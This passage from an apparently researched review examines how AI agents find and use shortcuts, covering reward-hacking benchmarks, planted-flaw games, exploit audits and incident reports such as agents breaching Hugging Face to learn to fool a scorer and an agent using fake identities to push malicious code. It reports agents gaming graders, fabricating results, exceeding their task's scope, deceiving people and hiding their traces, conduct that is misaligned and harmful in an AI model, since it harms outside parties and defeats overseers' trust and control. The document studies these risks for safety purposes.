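| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98 | 6–17 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| AppWorld | 91–100 | 0.3–6.3 | 40.5 | 43.1 |

The high discovery rates are weak evidence of exploration, because the AppWorld prompt included an instruction to run the help command. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the file in only 46% of the attempts in which it discovered the file. This low rate is more surprising because the prompt included an instruction to investigate every discovered file before starting the task.

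The rates are much higher over repeated attempts. When gpt-oss-120b had ten tries at each Terminal-Bench task, it interacted with the solution at least once on 82.5% of tasks. A low rate per attempt therefore offers little protection when a system gets many attempts.

### What changes the rate

On Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of attempts in which it used the solution from 11% to 37%. Most of the increase came from the agent using the solution more often once it had discovered it (46% of the time, up from 18%). Reasoning effort made almost no difference on AppWorld, where the agent used the solution in less than 1% of attempts.

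The model also interacted with the solution more often when prompted to explore. It did so in 23% of attempts with a basic prompt, 29% when told to explore its environment first, and 37% when told to investigate every file. Varying the sampling temperature between 0 and 1 had a negligible effect, so more randomness did not help. Keeping the model's reasoning from turn to turn did not help either, although it had greatly helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

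On SWE-Bench Verified, Engländer and colleagues found that giving agents a file editor in addition to a command line made them less likely to use a solution they had discovered. This held for both models tested, in both harnesses. In one harness, adding the editor cut gpt-oss-120b's overall interaction rate from 16% to 8%. The researchers suspect that an agent with a dedicated editor goes straight to editing and skips looking around.

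They also claim that the settings that most increase curiosity give the best performance on the original benchmarks, which is true of their prompts but not of the editor. In the same harness, the editor raised gpt-oss-120b's success on the original tasks from 6% to 51%.

Narrow fine-tuning also reduced interaction with the solution. The researchers trained one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader set of terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy completed more tasks in a single attempt (44% against 35%) but used the solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Given ten attempts, it no longer completed more tasks, and it still used the solution on fewer of them (27% against 42%). Both copies learned only from the shortest successful attempt at each training task. Those attempts leave out most detours, so training on them may have discouraged both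 copies from exploring.

### Overlooking or declining

Engländer and colleagues attribute the gap between discovery and use to a lack of "environmental curiosity", which they define as the capability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. Alternatively, the agents may recognise the solution and decline to use it because it looks like cheating. Getting better at exploring and interpreting what they find should lead agents to more exploits if they currently overlook shortcuts, but better exploration alone would change little if they decline to use them.

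The researchers had GLM-4.7 judge the attempts in which an agent discovered the solution but did not use it. The judge read the agent's reasoning from the three turns after each discovery. In more than 96% of these attempts on SWE-Bench Verified, the reasoning never mentioned the solution. The judge found no attempts on any benchmark in which the agent suspected a trap, and at most 5% in which it said it preferred its own approach.

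Two other results suggest that the models overlooked the solution. More reasoning led them to use it more often, whereas a model that declined on reflection would presumably use it less. When the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b as it came across the solution and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant, interaction with the solution rose from 37% to 53%.

On Terminal-Bench, however, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution file in about half of the attempts in which it didn't use the file, usually before continuing with its original plan. It had noticed the file in those cases, although it may not have understood its value. The judge had no separate category for refusing to cheat, so it may have counted refusals as a preference for the agent's own approach. A model trained to avoid anything that looks like cheating might also ignore the file without saying why.

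Telling the agent to run the solution file raised interaction to 95%. This shows that the agent could use the file, but the instruction also gave it permission, so the result fits either explanation.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives some support to the idea that models hold back from using exploits. It separates a model's ability to predict what an evaluator will accept from its tendency to exploit that knowledge. Instruction tuning appeared to strengthen the ability, while safety behaviour partly suppressed the hacking. The paper used coding tasks without injected solutions, so it shows only that this explanation is plausible.

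Failure to notice the solution probably explains most of the gap on SWE-Bench Verified, where the models' reasoning almost never mentioned it. The Terminal-Bench results are harder to interpret. Whether using the file would be cheating is also debatable, because nothing in the prompt forbade it and a user who wanted the job done might be annoyed by an agent that ignored a working script.

### Shortcuts in multi-step work

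*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks with shortcuts that are more clearly illegitimate. The tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. An agent can do the work, or copy answers from the grader's files, alter the code that measures its performance, or fabricate the results of a step it skipped. The prompt doesn't mention cheating or monitoring. An automatic classifier searches a log of the agent's actions for exploits, and a separate check tests whether the final answer is correct.

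In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log. It listed the files in its workspace, noticed a folder of grading data that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied the answers. This took two tool calls instead of about eight. Finding the shortcut required only a directory listing, so most of these agents could probably have found it. Differences in how often models use shortcuts like this therefore probably reflect willingness more than skill at finding them.

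The table gives results for eight of the 13 models, as percentages. The hard versions of the tasks have more data, tighter limits and extra checks. Thaman designed them to offer the same opportunities for exploits.

| Model | Success, overall | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
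| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had the two highest success rates, but one never used an exploit on the standard tasks and the other used one in almost 12% of cases. General ability is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model exploits flaws.

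The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and pretraining data, so comparing them gives better evidence about the cause. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

But R1-Zero also skipped the supervised training that V3 received, which could explain the gap equally well. The Claude 4.5 models also had some reinforcement learning, as part of a broader training process, and used no exploits on the standard tasks. Thaman calls the comparison observational and does not claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning. He also did not measure how well either model explores, so R1-Zero may search more widely than V3, or it may just be more likely to use the exploits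 it finds.

The samples are small. Each model attempted 10 instances from each of the four task families, plus 35 chains of up to seven linked steps. If each instance counts as six scored steps, this gives 275 observations per model, and V3's 0.6% represents one or two exploits. The rates for individual families are hard to reconcile with these numbers. With 60 scored steps in a family, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, but V3's reported rate for data processing is 0.4%. The large differences between models are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

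All 13 models used more exploits on the hard tasks. Thaman concludes that exploits become attractive when honest work gets more complex, even for models that avoid them on easier tasks. However, honest solutions to the hard tasks took about twice as many tool calls (23 versus 12), and longer runs give a model more chances to use an exploit. Length alone could account for R1-Zero's increase of about 60%. It is less convincing for GPT-4o, whose rate more than quadrupled. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be statistically reliable on their own.

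### Planted flaws in games

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) introduced Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of 21 text games with planted flaws and a simulated file system that the agent can access. In single-player games, the agent may find a bug in the game's code or a file containing the answer. In two-player games, it may find its opponent's private instructions or a file that lets it insert text into what the opponent reads. The software automatically flags any use of these flaws, so the researchers don't need a language model as a judge.

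The researchers had 12 models each play a series of three consecutive games in every environment, and repeated this five times. They counted a series as hacked if the agent used a flaw in any game. The share of series hacked, averaged over the four kinds of flaw, ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one kind of flaw poorly predicted its rate for another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened a hidden answer file but used bugs in the game code in 28% of series.

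The experiment that was most informative about exploration varied how hard it was to find the answer file in Wordle, a word-guessing game. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the file was. At the next, the agent had to list the contents of its home folder, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys. All five models tested used the file less often when it was harder to find. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it in every run when told its location and in none at any other level.

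Those two models were able and willing to use the file once they knew where it was. When they weren't told, a single directory listing would have revealed it, so their failure suggests that they didn't look. Being told the location may also have seemed like permission, as with the instruction to run the solution file in Terminal-Bench.

Several other conditions changed the rate:

- Most models hacked more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses.
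- Forbidding hacks reduced them but did not stop them altogether.
- Threatening to replace the model if it lost had little effect, and under pressure Claude and Gemini hacked less.
- When an agent remembered earlier games, it often took several games to hack for the first time and then almost always hacked again.

The last result resembles the way a hack becomes dominant during training, but here the weights are fixed and the habit depends on the agent's memory of the earlier games.

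This study and the one on solution injection both give agents a file containing the answer and record whether they open it. Engländer and colleagues count opening the file as healthy curiosity, while Roth and colleagues count it as a hack. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity rather than to cheat. They cite as evidence of intent that some agents repeat a hack and that some models describe their actions in their reasoning as cheating.

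In another of their examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed a bug in Wordle that would reveal part of the word, and apparently decided against using it because that would break the rules. It then considered looking for where the game stored the secret word. A model that declines to use one flaw may therefore still be willing to use another.

### Asking models to find exploits

These rates don't show how many flaws a model could find if it tried. In an audit reported in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), researchers told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass tasks without solving them. Without seeing the verifier's code, the models found exploits in 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) from five collections of terminal tasks. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare leading models, they found exploits in 47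 of 89 tasks.

A language model judged the 4,848 passing attempts and classed 75% as hacks rather than genuine solutions. The researchers checked the first 49 environments with a supposed hack by hand and found no false positives. Some exploits may have gone undiscovered, so the number of exploitable tasks could be higher. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) released a dataset with the same number of hacks by the same three models but counted 331 environments, so the exact number of exploitable environments is uncertain. They note that the exploits are specific to individual tasks, so an agent can't rely on one trick for all of them.

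Many tasks had several independent flaws, so fixing one would not have fixed the others. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions. Different attempts passed by installing fake packages, starting a fake process, or replacing the program that reports the resolutions.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also tested in the game experiments, where their average unprompted rates were 8.5% and 20.2%. These rates measure propensity, while the audit measures capability, but one shouldn't be subtracted from the other because the tasks differ and the audit counts a task as exploitable if any model succeeds once. For example, if a model exploited a flaw in 10% of independent attempts at each task, ten attempts at each would expose about 65% of tasks.

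*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) allows a closer comparison. It plants hidden solutions and readable tests in the 89 tasks of a revised Terminal-Bench, so researchers can run the same model on the same flaws with different instructions. Its automatic checks detect only the planted hacks.

Zeng and colleagues also tested how much the difficulty of finding a flaw limits a model that is already trying to cheat. They told three models to attack 102 selected Terminal-Bench tasks, first with no help and then with access to the verifier's code. The success rate rose from 70% to 99% of attempts for Claude Opus 5, from 44% to 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 23% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Gemini in particular, finding the flaw was the main obstacle. Better exploration might close some of this gap, although reading the code also helps an attacker work out how to exploit a flaw.

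### Exploration skill and exploit discovery

No published study appears to measure exploration skill and exploit discovery separately in the same models. Such a study would be the most direct test of the risk claim. Larger models did not explore more broadly in the grid worlds that Çağatan and Zhao used, so those results can't show what happens when exploration improves.

In their game experiments, Roth and colleagues report how often each model won without hacking, which is at best a loose measure of exploration. Across the 12 models, the correlation between this win rate and the average hack rate is about 0.33. It falls to 0.08 without Gemma 4 31B, which was by far the worst player. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

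The prompt experiment on solution injection gives better evidence within a single model. Telling gpt-oss-120b to explore and investigate every file raised both its success on the original Terminal-Bench, from 40% to 44.5%, and its use of injected solutions as a shortcut, from 23% to 37%. But investigating every file includes opening the one with the solution, so the second increase may reflect obedience as much as exploration.

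The audit suggests that a model can find many exploits without being good at exploring unfamiliar environments. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the three models that found exploits in more than half of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, but it had scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, though the harness used there discarded its reasoning. The contrast fits the earlier point about prior knowledge, because terminal tasks use familiar software and testing methods.

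## Security breaches and unplanned routes in tests and deployment

Each exploit in that audit had to get past only one verifier, whereas taking over a computer network requires many successful steps in a row on several machines. In 2026, agents took over simulated networks on testers' instructions, and also took over real networks without being asked to.

### Attacks on request

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Capturing it takes 32 steps, from a first survey to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In *Anthropic Claude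 Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) quotes an AISI post reporting that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May, and that it captured a second simulated network, which no model had captured before, in 3 of 10.

An attacker has to explore to some extent to find out what is on the network and how to get from one machine to the next. But a model can also get further by knowing more standard attacks or making fewer mistakes. If each step has the same chance of success and one failure ends the attempt, a model needs a success rate of 96.3% per step to finish 3 times in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 times in 10. An improvement of about two percentage points per step, whatever its cause, would therefore double the completion rate. Persistence also matters, since the models were still making progress as they approached the limit of 100 million tokens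 (units of text) per attempt.

These results measure capability. AISI told the model to attack, gave it network access and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. The simulation also had no active defenders, so AISI says it can't be sure whether the model could break into a well-defended system. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* overstated this as a finding that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks.

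Finding a previously unknown vulnerability is better evidence of search, because a model can't have read about that flaw in training. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview is exceptionally good at this. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI describes how its agents found several unknown flaws over several weeks in Artifactory, the JFrog program that supplied them with software packages. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the repairs, so the evidence for them doesn't come from OpenAI alone.

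A model trained on descriptions of thousands of old flaws can predict where new ones are likely to be. The agents didn't always need to find a new flaw, though. In July, some of them found that the machine they were running on had a recently published vulnerability, fetched the published exploit and adapted it.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents found most of these flaws during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives the agent a program with a particular vulnerability, which it must use to retrieve secret data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

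Some of the tasks were impossible because the vulnerability didn't allow the attack. On 8 July, an agent with such a task found that it could leave messages in Artifactory, which all the agents shared, and asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used Artifactory as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

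Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They looked for clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details that people had accidentally made public. The next day, agents used flaws in the company's systems to run their own code there. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

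The agents were trying to get round a review of their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never switched on any such review, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think learning how the scorer worked was the stronger motive, and note that many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The researchers used AI agents to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 showed interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. When required to choose one main motive for each agent, the labelling agents chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about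 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely.

### Whether the agents were exploring

Some of what the agents did is directed exploration in the strict sense. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't observe the scorer. Several agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the message board when the scorer ran. A mistake could spoil an agent's own result, and the only benefit was information for the other agents. One of these programs did reveal part of the command that started the scorer.

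Another agent considered a riskier version and decided against it. It was already more than 90% confident in the calculated flag. It estimated that the experiment would help only in the remaining cases, which it put at under 5%, and would carry a risk of perhaps more than 20% to its own task. This is the same kind of calculation as in the paper test with the camera.

After one agent tried to restart its own container and never came back, other agents warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the breach, concluded that during the attack the agent was mapping out what it could do and wasn't trying to break things.

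However, the agents did not always explore well. They spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. When waves of restarts interrupted their work, one agent inferred a regular schedule from only two waves and persuaded others to hurry, but no wave came at the predicted time.

Of the 700 agents, a single one found both the login details and the first flaw in Hugging Face's systems, and another was the first to run code there. Hundreds of others then joined in, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours. The number 700 therefore reflects how fast the discovery spread, not how many agents could have made it. An attack of this kind may need only one successful explorer if other agents can copy it.

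The experiments with injected solutions left it unclear whether agents had overlooked a shortcut or declined to use it. There is less doubt here because agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One refused to take part for ethical reasons, but such concerns very rarely stopped the others.

### Other explanations for the breach

The agents started looking for another route largely because some tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method, which is more than the 22% that no model has solved.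 If both figures are right, models have passed some tasks by a method the designers did not intend.

OpenAI had also trained the internal research model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent. Agents that used more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. More reasoning may have made them better explorers, or just given them more time to come across the board.

With tens of thousands of agents running, some were likely to find a way out by luck, and the message board made each discovery available to all the rest. The early discoveries alone therefore don't show that a typical agent explored well. The agents' later achievements are harder to attribute to how many were running, because they built on each other's results.

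The model may already have known this route. During training in May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began to use Artifactory as a message board, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet through it. OpenAI says that it trained the internal model during this period, and that training reinforced the use of improvised channels. In July, the agent that started the main board asked others for help about seven hours after discovering that it could write to Artifactory. The delay suggests that the agent worked out the idea itself, but earlier training may have made the idea easier to find.

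Training had rewarded this kind of probing more generally. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment widely, discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, and used this to change the time. It received a reward, which made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing increased during one of the model's training runs. The agents may therefore have explored in July partly because undirected variation had earned a reward during training, and the training algorithm had turned it into a habit.

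Finally, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. After the breach, it built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. With the instructions and harness from OpenAI's consumer products, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. The weights were the same in both conditions, so a model that can find such a route may still rarely take it.

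Several of these explanations are compatible with directed exploration. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to explore, and persistence gives it time to do so. Prior knowledge and sheer numbers are more direct alternatives, because either could have produced some of the discoveries without directed exploration.

### AISI's 122 runs

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

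| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

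AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of anything. But AISI had not anticipated their plan of approaching real people, and had not forbidden it. Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

AISI says that the agent kept searching for a way through a hard task, which suggests exploration. But human attackers also invent identities and pressure reviewers, so the model may have known the tactic from its training data. To distinguish exploration from recall, a researcher would have to check whether the agent turned to deception because of something it learned from earlier attempts, or was just trying familiar tactics one after another.

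AISI's set-up also contributed. AISI had disabled the developers' safety filters, and in several runs a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended limits. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. It is also unclear whether or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

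The apparently large gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from runs that were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity.

### Anthropic's disclosure, and some corrections

Anthropic has also reported incidents. AISI cites them, along with OpenAI's and its own, as a sign that harm can come from capable agents exceeding their authority during internal research, as well as from people misusing public models. AISI doesn't describe what Anthropic's agents did, so we can't tell from its account whether they explored.

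OpenAI revised its first account of the Hugging Face breach several times. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. OpenAI also said that the AISI incident was separate and that its forthcoming model, Astra, was not involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, another internal model in Astra's family regained control of Artifactory on 19 July, using keys and code that earlier agents had left there. Because that model relied on access left by earlier agents, the episode is weak evidence about its own ability to explore.

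### What incident reports can establish

The Hugging Face breach almost certainly happened. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, and login details in OpenAI's records matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face also discovered the attack first, which is hard to reconcile with the publicity stunt that some commentators suspected, according to Pinsent Masons. One well-documented case is enough to establish a capability, and these cases show that agents can find and use routes that their testers did not foresee.

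The reports are much less informative about rates. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it ran. If it ran 20,000, 3.5% joined the attack, and if it ran 90,000, fewer than 1% did. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 come from one hacking challenge under permissive conditions, and AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

People also have to notice an incident and take it seriously before they will report it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board, and decided the test could continue.

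The causes are also uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises. Their agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. OpenAI examined the training runs, but its examination was not independent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for fuller inquiries into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

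None of these reports shows what a weaker explorer would have done in the same position. It might have given up on the impossible task, or joined the board a day later and copied the others. AISI comes closest to a comparison because it gave seven models the same kind of challenge, but it doesn't report how well each one explores. The five models that took no unsanctioned actions may have been worse at finding such routes, less persistent or more restrained. In its test with different instructions, OpenAI kept the model the same and changed the safeguards. To test the effect of exploration ability, a researcher could instead keep the safeguards the same, in a properly sealed copy of the environment, and compare models that differ mainly in how well they explore.
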